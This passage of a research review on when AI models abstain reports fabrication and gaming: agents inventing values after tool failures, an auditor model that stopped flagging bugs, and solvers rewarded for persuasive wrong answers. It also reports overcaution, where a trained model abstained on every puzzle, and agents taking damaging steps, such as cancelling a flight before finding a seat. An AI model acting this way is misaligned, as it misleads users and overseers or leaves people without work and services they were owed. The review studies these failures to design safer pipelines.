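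The disagreement with Kirichenko and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, whereas Li and colleagues started from a raw model without that training. The mathematical training also had two stages, in which the model first imitated worked solutions and then practised by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues examined such stages separately in another family of models and found that post-training as a whole raised recall, but that the final stage of rewards for correct answers lowered it. The combined effect of the stages can therefore be a rise or a fall in recall.

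The training also reduced unnecessary abstentions. The published precision and abstention rates imply that, with the abstention prompt, the untrained model abstained on about 9% of the answerable questions and the trained model on about 4%. Some of the lost recall therefore came from the trained model answering more often in general.

After training, the model still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions when given the ordinary prompt. It is a small open model, and the main models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so neither paper shows how the strongest models of late 2026 handle such questions.

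### Agents that should stop

An agent is a model that can act, for example by sending emails or changing files, so it can do damage before it replies to the user. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled the booking before finding that no suitable seat existed. They honestly reported that the rebooking had failed, but the traveller was left without a flight.

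The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. In one task, the user wants a briefing on a policy document that should be the approved 2024 draft. The file's own data gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025, so the agent should stop and raise the conflict. In 166 pairs, an agent can see the problem from the instruction or the list of tools. In the other 97, it has to discover the problem while working.

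An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25% on average. This prevents an agent from scoring well by abstaining too often, which a test of only unanswerable questions would reward.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. The pairing makes the scores look harsh, since an agent that was right 77% of the time on each side, with independent errors, would get only about 59% of the pairs right. But skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining, so a more capable agent is not necessarily safer to leave unsupervised.

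The results are limited because each model ran each task only once and a language model wrote the tasks and environments. Three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed, so faulty tasks can explain only a small part of the failures. The models date from May 2026 or earlier. The study's definition of abstention is also broader than the one used for solvers, because it includes stopping when an action would be harmful.

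An agent can also abstain in part, by completing the safe steps and leaving out only the one it should not take. In the flight example, it could search for a window seat, find none, keep the original booking and ask the traveller what to do. The person who takes over then has a search result and an intact booking. Scoring the response only as a success or a failure would hide either the unfinished step or the useful work already done.

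### How a response gets its label

All these rates depend on how a grader, usually a program, decides which responses are abstentions, and the definitions conflict. Wei and colleagues count a hedged answer as wrong if it commits to a false claim. In AbstentionBench, a response can count as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or caveats, or answers only part of the question. Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so an agent that silently stops halfway has not abstained. The same response could therefore raise a solver's guess rate on one test and lower it on another.

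Applying a definition of abstention also produces errors. AbstentionBench uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to label whether each response is an abstention, and on a sample those labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Li and colleagues start with simple rules and matching, and use a model only when those fail.

A detector that is right 88% of the time may be good enough to compare models over thousands of questions, but it can cause serious problems in a router, the part of a pipeline that decides where each response goes next. Suppose the detector is equally accurate on abstentions and answers, and the router sends every response labelled as an abstention to a person and releases the rest. The table shows what happens to 1,000 responses from three solvers. The first abstains as rarely as o4-mini did on SimpleQA, and the third as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

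| Real abstentions per 1,000 | Abstentions sent to a person | Answers sent to a person by mistake | Abstentions released as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 119 | 1 |
| 100 | 88 | 108 | 12 |
| 520 | 458 | 58 | 62 |

About 93% of the cases that reach a person are really answers with the first solver, compared with only about 11% with the third. The detector is equally accurate with both solvers, so to judge its router, a team also has to know how often its solver abstains, and check again when it changes the solver.

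The mistakes in the table do different kinds of harm. If the router labels a hedged answer as an abstention and passes on only the problem, a person may start from scratch on something the solver already solved. Attaching the solver's response to the case largely avoids this. If the router misses an abstention, it releases a message such as "I could prove only the first case" as though it were a solution. A human reader would notice at once, but a program that checks only for a finished file might accept it. Real detectors may also make one mistake more often than the other, since hedged answers are easily confused with abstentions.

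A router that reads only the final message makes a worse mistake with agents. The agent that cancelled the flight and then reported failure looks as if it abstained, so a person would receive the case as a task not yet started. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having a program search the agent's action log for the critical step and a language model read the final message. On tasks that involve such a step, an agent gets credit for abstaining only if it left the step undone and said so.

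Another solution is to give the solver a separate way to abstain, so that nobody has to interpret its wording. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from Artificial Analysis, an agent finishes by calling one of two tools. One submits its files, and the other abandons the task and gives a brief reason. But the instructions allow the second tool only when the task is impossible, and add "Do not use it to escape difficulty." An agent therefore has no permitted way to abstain from a task that is possible but beyond its ability, so a router that counted only abandoned tasks would miss the cases where a person could help most.

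## How a solver is made to abstain

A separate way to abstain helps only if the system uses it on the right problems. Software outside the solver can withhold answers with low confidence scores, or developers can train the solver to reply "I don't know." Researchers have compared these methods mainly on open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because most require access to a model's internal values or the ability to retrain it.

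### Thresholding a confidence score

The simplest method releases a finished answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise, leaving the solver itself unchanged. The score can come from several places:

- Token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. A program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer, or averages them.
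- Agreement between samples. The program asks the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. "Semantic entropy" measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.
- Self-verification. As in Moon's filter, the model judges its own answer, and the score is the probability it gives to "True".
- A probe. This is a small classifier that learns, from answers already marked right or wrong, to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

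Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared self-verification with two scores based on token probabilities. The comparison used multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows the results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained most from checking its own answers.

| Score | ARC: coverage at 10% error | ARC: coverage at 20% error | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA: error at 80% coverage |
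|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 44.4% |
| Self-verification | 46.3% | 66.6% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| Total log-probability | 33.4% | 67.9% | 11.8% | 37.5% |

If no more than 10% of the released answers may be wrong, self-verification raises coverage on ARC-Challenge from 0.9% to 46.3%. But the average log-probability is a very weak baseline. It gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one only about 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The total log-probability needs no second call to the model and already reaches 33.4%, and at 20% error it is slightly ahead of self-verification. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the total also changes which option the model picks.)

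On TruthfulQA, self-verification was only modestly better than the average log-probability and worse than the total. This may be because a model that has absorbed a misconception will also confirm it when asked, though Phalod's experiment does not establish this. Some smaller models did much worse. TinyLlama-1.1B scored the right answer higher only 36% of the time on TruthfulQA, so raising the threshold would tend to remove its correct answers first. For Qwen-1.5B, self-verification was either slightly better or clearly worse than the average log-probability, depending on how the check was worded.

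Agreement between samples is often a better guide. When Zhang and colleagues withheld answers using semantic entropy, a measure of how much the samples differ in meaning, about 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 59% when they withheld the same number by average log-probability. This method requires several complete attempts at every question, which is a lot if one attempt takes hours. It also cannot detect a mistake that the solver makes every time.

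These experiments used short answers or fixed options, and it is unclear how the scores would carry over to proofs. Two correct proofs of a theorem may share almost no steps, so a program can't easily tell whether they agree. The token probabilities of a ten-page argument depend on its wording as well as its mathematics. Self-verification carries over most naturally, and the verifier in Aletheia is a more elaborate version of it.

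### Choosing the threshold from known cases

Because confidence scores are often not accurate probabilities, conformal risk control chooses the threshold from cases with known answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use this procedure:

1. Run the solver on a calibration set of questions with known answers, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
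2. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, count the answers it would release and the errors among them.
3. From those two counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that should hold with 95% confidence.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose upper limit is no higher than the target, here 10%. If there is none, abstain on everything.

The method guarantees that, for at least 95% of the calibration sets one might have drawn, on average no more than 10% of the answers released in future will be wrong. This guarantee does not apply to any single answer. The method works with any confidence score, but a poor score leads to low coverage. Gemma-3-4B, whose scores did not separate right from wrong answers well, could release only 29% of its answers on ARC-Challenge, compared with 85% for Qwen3-4B.

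The calibration set must be fairly large. If a threshold releases m answers and all of them are right, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). A 10% target therefore needs at least 29 released answers without an error, or 46 with one error. A 1% target needs 299 without an error. Getting all ten problems in a FirstProof batch right would show only that a solver's error rate is probably below 26%.

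Even without any change in the questions, measured error exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of Salem and colleagues' trials, about twice the 5% the guarantee allows. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the formula for the upper limit already accounts for its size. Two other causes seem more likely. The procedure picks the loosest of 100 thresholds after looking at the data, which makes a lucky result more likely than a limit meant for one threshold allows for. The test sets were also small, so measured error could exceed 10% even when the true error rate did not.

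The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the old ones. Changing the prompt can break this assumption. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, 20% of the released answers were wrong. Recalibrating on the new prompt brought the error rate back to 7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. Replacing the solver with a newer version would presumably require recalibration too.

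A bound that holds on average can also fail for a subgroup. Suppose half of the released answers are to easy questions, with 2% wrong, and half are to hard questions, with 18% wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, which meets a 10% bound, but someone who asks only hard questions gets nearly twice that rate. If hard questions grow to three quarters of the released answers, the overall error rate rises to 14% and exceeds the bound.

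Salem and colleagues tested this by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raising the share of hard questions from a third to a half. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% bound in 47% of trials, partly because they had defined difficulty using the same score as the threshold. When they used another model's scores to define difficulty, it exceeded the bound in 31% of trials, still far above 5%.

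Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty nearly eliminated the violations for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Salem and colleagues propose a stricter method, meant to protect every group at once, which lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 48%. Each group also needs its own calibration cases, so the method is hardest to use for the groups with the fewest cases.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels can make the procedure too cautious. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, the error stayed below the bound, but Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to under 9%. Most of the flips turned a right answer into an apparent error. This could matter in fields where experts disagree about whether a solution is correct.

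### Stopping partway through an attempt

Both methods above wait for a finished answer, so they use as much computing on the problems they abstain from as on the ones they answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can abstain while the model is still reasoning. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r points. Before each new token, a probe uses the model's internal activations to estimate V, the chance that the final answer will be right. If V is below r, the system stops and abstains.

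To build the probe, researchers let the model finish many attempts and mark each final answer right or wrong. Every position in an attempt then gets the same mark as its final answer. A probe that fits these marks well estimates the chance that any partial attempt will end in a right answer, accounting for how often the model recovers from an early mistake.

With a perfect estimate of V, the rule always earns at least as many points on average as finishing every attempt, and at least as many as deciding from the question alone. It can still earn less than a rule that waits, because an attempt that looks poor now may improve. Suppose r is 0.5 and V is 0.4, and the next step is equally likely to show that the approach has an 80% chance of success or that it is hopeless. Stopping now earns 0.5, while taking one more step and then deciding earns 0.65 on average, before accounting for the computation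 the step takes. The rule seems especially likely to stop too early on research problems, where a solver may try several approaches that fail before finding one that works.

The experiments used two small models on school and competition mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that made that decision from the question or at a fixed point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

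Those percentages don't show the large loss of coverage. Per hundred problems, Phi-3 gave about 6 correct answers instead of 16, and about 4 wrong ones instead of 84. Qwen gave about 9 correct answers instead of 43. For Qwen, the change is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

This saves less compute than deciding before the attempt starts. At a 10% abstention rate, the method saved 63% to 86% of the tokens that deciding from the question alone would have saved, and at a 90% rate it saved 92% to 95%. If all attempts were equally long, that would be about 6% to 9% of all tokens at the 10% rate and 83% to 86% at the 90% rate. Even at the 10% rate, the system stopped in the first half of an attempt on average.

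A probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on school problems worked nearly as well on competition problems, without retraining. Its estimates ranked attempts well but were not accurate probabilities. It is therefore safer to choose the share of problems to abstain on and find the threshold that produces it, rather than set r directly. The method needs access to the model's activations, so an outside user of a closed model can't add it.

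### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstained

The remaining approach trains the solver itself to decide when to abstain, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts training problems, and the training process makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Three-valued rewards typically give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer.

This can work because of how training uses these rewards. In GRPO, a common method, the model gives a group of responses to the same problem, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Suppose c responses are correct, w are wrong and the rest abstain. The average reward is below zero when c is less than λw, so abstaining, which earns 0, is better than average exactly when c/(c + w) is below λ/(1 + λ). This is the threshold from Chow's rule, applied to the model's own success rate on the problem.

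In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set λ at 1, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average results when it had no documents to consult. R-Tuning is an older method that trains the model by imitation to reply "I don't know" to questions it never got right in repeated attempts.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
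|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 16% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 1% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 69% |

Training with the three-valued reward produced 10 fewer correct answers and about 58 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than training for accuracy alone. R-Tuning avoided about as many wrong answers but lost nearly twice as many correct ones. When the questions came with retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on one of the question sets fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

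*Honesty over Accuracy* calls its version Reinforced Hesitation and varies λ. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with λ = 0 got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1 it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, losing one correct answer for every five errors avoided. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered errors to 2.75%, but abstentions rose to 34% and correct answers fell to about 63%, a loss of about seven correct answers for each additional error avoided.

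A high penalty can also make training fail. On logic puzzles, a model trained with λ = 10 for a time abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, before recovering to about 10%. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This is hard to reverse partly because when every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the group comparison gives training no signal.

A trained model may abstain on a puzzle in one attempt and solve it in another. When the researchers gave a model trained with λ = 1 the same puzzle again each time it abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its abstentions came from an unlucky line of reasoning rather than a lack of ability, and another attempt costs much less than human review.

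It is unclear how well the penalty controls abstention. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, which should have moved the threshold between 25% and 75%, but coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Two later schemes, UCPO and TIAR, adjust the credit for abstaining during training to prevent coverage from clustering in this way. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such adjustments fully solve the problem, citing an analysis by Che and colleagues (2026) that traces it to vanishing training signals. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a single model trained to read λ from its prompt also responded only weakly to changes in λ, so a developer who needs several levels of caution may have to train several models.

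### Training a solver to hand problems over

A model can also be trained to decide whether to abstain before it attempts a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. They first let the model try each problem five times. In mathematics, they count a problem as solvable if at least one attempt is right, and the model earns +1 for a choice that matches this label and −1 for one that doesn't.

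On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's trained decision to answer or abstain scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for agreement between five samples. The trained model needed only about 151 tokens per problem to decide, without solving it first. However, a problem counts as solvable if the model solves it once in five attempts, so a model that chose perfectly could still get many answers wrong if it tried each problem only once.

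How the model learns this choice strongly affects both how much of its ability it keeps and how well it chooses. When Yang and colleagues trained models to imitate labels without explanations, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning left performance essentially intact. Models that learned by imitating written explanations kept more of their ability but chose less well. One of them chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its choices were right, a lower share than if it had chosen to solve every problem.

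### Rewarding efficient reasoning

A solver may also need to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first tested how people handle such questions. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then judged whether six new ones were answerable and typed either an answer or what was missing. The questions covered school mathematics and common sense.

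People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than they recognised answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both, but the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a difference of up to about a fifth in either direction. For simple questions, then, noticing that something is missing takes a person roughly as much work as answering. The study can't show whether this holds for specialists, who may spend weeks on a research question before finding that it is badly posed.

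Reasoning models tended to write more when they should have abstained. Before retraining, four models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning.

The new reward penalises reasoning that continues after the model first mentions the missing information. It is 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n, where a is 1 for the right outcome and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information, which a second model identifies. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains receives 0.625. If it stops at sentence 10 and abstains, it receives 1.

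After this training, the four models' reasoning was 44% shorter on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues put the average gain in recognising unanswerable questions at 17.5 percentage points in their results and at 14.7% in their abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 points when they simply penalised length.

Training on the same questions without a reward for efficiency also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the clearest benefit of the new reward is that it saves computing. The reward also addresses only missing information, because a solver stuck on a complete but difficult problem has no sentence about a gap in the question to stop at.

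### Trained abstention against thresholding

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared trained abstention with a simpler method, which trains the model only for accuracy and then applies a threshold to a confidence score. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table gives average selective risk at matched coverage, with a probe as the confidence score. Coverage differs between rows, so the rows can't be compared.

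| Trained method | Trained abstention | Threshold, original model | Threshold, accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL, three versions | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |

Thresholding an accuracy-trained model beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points, UCPO by 9.4 and TruthRL by 1.5. The lead over TruthRL is not secure, because the method won 17 of 27 comparisons and its advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse on average. Without the accuracy training, thresholding lost to TruthRL by about 4 points, because TruthRL also improves the answers.

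*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a different result on competition mathematics. Whenever wrong answers carried a penalty, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than applying a threshold to the confidence that the model had learned to state in words. The two findings are compatible, since stated confidence may be a poorer guide than a probe, and the tasks differed. Nobody has yet compared the methods at matched coverage on long proofs.

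The choice of score also matters because accuracy training can damage the signals a threshold relies on. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training often made token probabilities, self-verification and agreement between samples noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after the training held up much better, but it needs a new set of marked answers each time the solver changes.

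Because the threshold performs about as well as TruthRL, the choice between them may depend on practical differences. A threshold can be loosened when reviewers have time and tightened when they don't, while a trained model stays near one level of coverage. When a solver abstains because of a threshold, reviewers also have a complete answer to check or build on, whereas a solver trained to reply "I don't know" may leave only its reasoning.

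## What each failure does to the later stages of a pipeline

A failure at one stage of a pipeline becomes the next stage's input. Its effect there depends largely on whether that stage can detect it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a failure "signaled" if the system detects it and warns the user, and "unsignaled" if it does not.

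In this terminology, an abstention resembles a signalled failure and a wrong answer resembles an unsignalled one. A verifier corresponds to a detecting mechanism, which can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The term "silent failure" could be confused with "silent error". A silent failure means that a system delivers nothing at all, whereas this report uses "silent error" for a wrong answer that nobody catches.

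The comparison is imperfect because a database that returns nothing has failed at its function, while a solver that abstains on a question with missing information has responded correctly. The warnings also come from different sources. In the 2004 account, a mechanism that checks the delivered service produces the warning, whereas a solver's "I don't know" may reflect only a rough estimate of its chances of answering correctly. And while an ordinary program reacts to an error code in a fixed way, a language model may miss a warning, or detect a mistake that came without one.

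### A five-stage example

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each building on the one before, and any mistake spoils the final result. If each stage is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, all five are right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs. The other 41% end in an undetected error.

Now suppose each stage is still right 90% of the time, but abstains 8% of the time and is wrong only 2% of the time. An abstention halts the run and sends it to a person. The results are:

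- finished and right: 0.9⁵ = 59%
- finished with an undetected error: 0.92⁵ − 0.9⁵ = 6.9%
- halted for review: 1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%

The pipeline is right no more often than before, but only about 10% of the runs it finishes are wrong, down from 41%. However, a third of all runs now wait for a person.

About 4% of halted runs, or 1.3% of all runs, also contain an earlier mistake. The share rises the later a run halts, and is about 8% for runs that halt at the fifth stage. If one of these runs contains an earlier mistake, a reviewer who supplies only the missing fifth step would complete a result that was already wrong.

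The example makes abstention look better than it is, because its solvers abstain only where they would have been wrong. In practice, thresholds and training also cause solvers to withhold right answers. If each stage were right 80% of the time, abstained 18% of the time and was wrong 2% of the time, undetected errors would fall a little further, to 4.3% of runs. But only 33% of runs would finish with the right result, and 63% would halt.

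The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that each stage has the same chances of being right, wrong or abstaining whatever happened earlier. The 41% figure requires only that a stage with correct input be right 90% of the time. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect the figure, because the run is already spoiled.

The 6.9% figure for undetected errors is more sensitive to how later stages respond to faulty input. If a later stage abstains on half of its faulty inputs, undetected errors fall to 2.8% of runs, and runs that halt after an earlier mistake rise to 5.4%. If it never abstains, perhaps because the faulty input looks convincing, undetected errors rise to 8.2%.

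Mistakes may also cluster on the hardest problems. In the extreme case, all five stages fail on the same 10% of problems, so only 10% of runs go wrong, instead of the 41% expected if the stages failed independently. But stages that fail on the same problems are poor at catching each other's mistakes, a particular concern when the same model runs all of them.

An agent's errors are also not independent, because it builds on its own earlier output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors can compound as a result. In the five-stage example, this would not spoil any more runs, but it would leave a reviewer with more to undo.

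### Measured error propagation

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, typically changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

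The errors became harder to spot as they moved through the pipeline. GPT-4o, judging without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. The study illustrates why with a wrong cost figure for Boeing. The analyst calculates a growth rate from it, the writer attributes the growth to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves an internally consistent report.

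A second experiment compared different places to check the figures, using a program that looked for mismatches with reference values.

| Where the program checked | Planted errors surviving in the final report | Reports free of planted errors | Consistency score, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After each handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

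Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. But their experiment does not isolate timing, because the final check could only flag an error, while the checks between agents also passed on corrections. The comparison would be fairer if the final check could send the report back for repair. The checks also relied on reference values, which rarely exist for hard problems.

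About 39% of the planted errors disappeared without any checking. A mistake therefore does not always spoil the result, although the five-stage example assumes it does. Avižienis and colleagues made the same point about computer systems, where a program may overwrite a bad value before anything uses it.

The experiment also shows that more errors escape when checks tend to miss the same ones. On their own, the checks at the three handoffs caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, 10.6% of the errors would have escaped all three, but 23.1% did. The second and third checks together caught only about 6% of the errors the first had missed, presumably because all three used the same method.

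In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure but did not use the correction, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the drop in the consistency score to these gaps. A model assigned that score without access to the true figures. A gap makes a report less complete, but a reader can see it and look up the number.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of connecting agents, using three open models and questions that require facts from several documents. When they put a false statement into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, either because that agent rejected the false statement or because its effect rarely reached the final answer.

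A mistake in reading the original problem is likely to do more harm than a slip by one of several agents. The harm also depended on how the agents were arranged. When the agents shared false input, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when the agents worked in rounds of feedback. The largest model had the highest accuracy in every arrangement, but still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents saw the error.

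Finding the source of an error can be difficult too. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the outputs. They were right 43% of the time when they chose the agent whose own behaviour had changed most, and 77% of the time when they used a method that also accounted for errors inherited from earlier agents.

### What later stages do with a signal

An abstention helps later stages only if they receive it and act on it. Often the uncertainty is lost at the handoff. For example, a stage may pass on a figure without flagging that the choice of figure was uncertain, so the next stage treats it as settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem confidence laundering.

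Even a failure can look like a success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash request a value, such as a bank balance, from a tool that always failed. A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a database search. They counted a response as dishonest if the model gave an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding one.

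The model was instructed to base its answer on the tool's output. It gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error or a timeout, but 45.3% of its responses were dishonest when the tool reported "ok" but had blanked out the value. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 8.1% for empty results.

One added instruction required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and explained when to choose "FAILED". It cut the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. A program can also easily read this label and halt the run. However, every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. A developer would need to test the label on successful calls too before relying on it.

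AI agents sometimes make up an answer even after a clear error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one tool call go wrong in each run. Across the 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and answered correctly in 45.6%, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%.

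| Fault | Correct | Wrong or unsupported answer | Failure reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a table and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of incomplete data, because in 84 of these runs the fault left the tool's output unchanged.

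The tasks affected by each fault also differed, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a controlled version that changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and in 16.0% with an explicit denial, whereas Sethi and colleagues found a rate of zero for reported errors. Kaynar and colleagues used different models, and their tasks had several steps and other possible sources of data, which may have given the agents more material for a plausible answer.

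Checking answers afterwards helped least when data was incomplete. A monitoring system that combined a stronger model with programs that compared answers to tool outputs cut wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data was incomplete. In most of those runs, the system never intervened, because no error message had appeared. The $32,000 total would also pass a comparison with the tool's output, since it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

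Later stages also need the option to abstain. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined agents that received a warning with a suspect result. Many mentioned the warning and reported lower confidence, but 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, with a range of 0% to 59% across models. The prompt had no effect without evidence that something was wrong. A pipeline that requires an answer from every stage can therefore turn an earlier abstention into a wrong answer.

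### Training a solver and an auditor together

These experiments used models as their developers had released them. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Princeton trained a solver and a checker together. The solver writes a Python program or abstains. A second model, the auditor, reads the program and either writes a test intended to expose a bug or declines to flag it. The benchmark's own tests then establish whether the program was right. Each outcome has a value:

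| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Right program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, flagged (caught error) | 0.5 |
| Abstention | 0.1 |
| Right program, flagged (false alarm) | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not flagged (missed error) | −1.0 |

The values measure how well the whole system does. The rewards that train the two models are separate and can change during training. Agarwal and colleagues justify this with a simple model of inspection. Suppose the solver gains 0.2 by giving a persuasive wrong answer instead of a right one, and loses 1 if the auditor checks it. The solver then does worse on average by cheating if the auditor checks more than 20% of answers. If the penalty doubles to 2, that threshold falls to 10%.

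But checking also takes effort, so the auditor checks less as wrong answers become rarer. At the model's equilibrium, the solver's error rate depends only on the auditor's rewards, so doubling the solver's penalty leaves the error rate unchanged and halves the amount of checking.

To avoid this trap, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards before each of 80 training rounds. It favoured sets that had recently led to higher total value, but kept trying the others. The researchers compared this adaptive method with two fixed sets of rewards and with training the solver alone.

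On 200 held-out tasks with eight samples each, the adaptive method reduced wrong attempts from 61.9% of samples to 28.6%. The three baselines ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On 400 programming-contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, wrong attempts made up 56.75% of samples with the adaptive method and 84% with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

One baseline failed as the inspection model predicts. About halfway through training with the other fixed set of rewards, the auditor declined to flag programs 99.7% of the time. Under those rewards, the solver earned 0.1 whether it abstained or submitted a wrong program that went uncaught, so it had nothing to gain by abstaining.

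The evidence for the adaptive method itself is weak. Each method had only one training run, on a coding model with 7 billion parameters, so chance may explain part of the difference. The controller also used all eight sets of rewards almost equally, between 8 and 11 times each, and its final estimates of their value were close together. The benefit may therefore have come from varying the rewards rather than choosing them well. A run that picked them at random would help test this.

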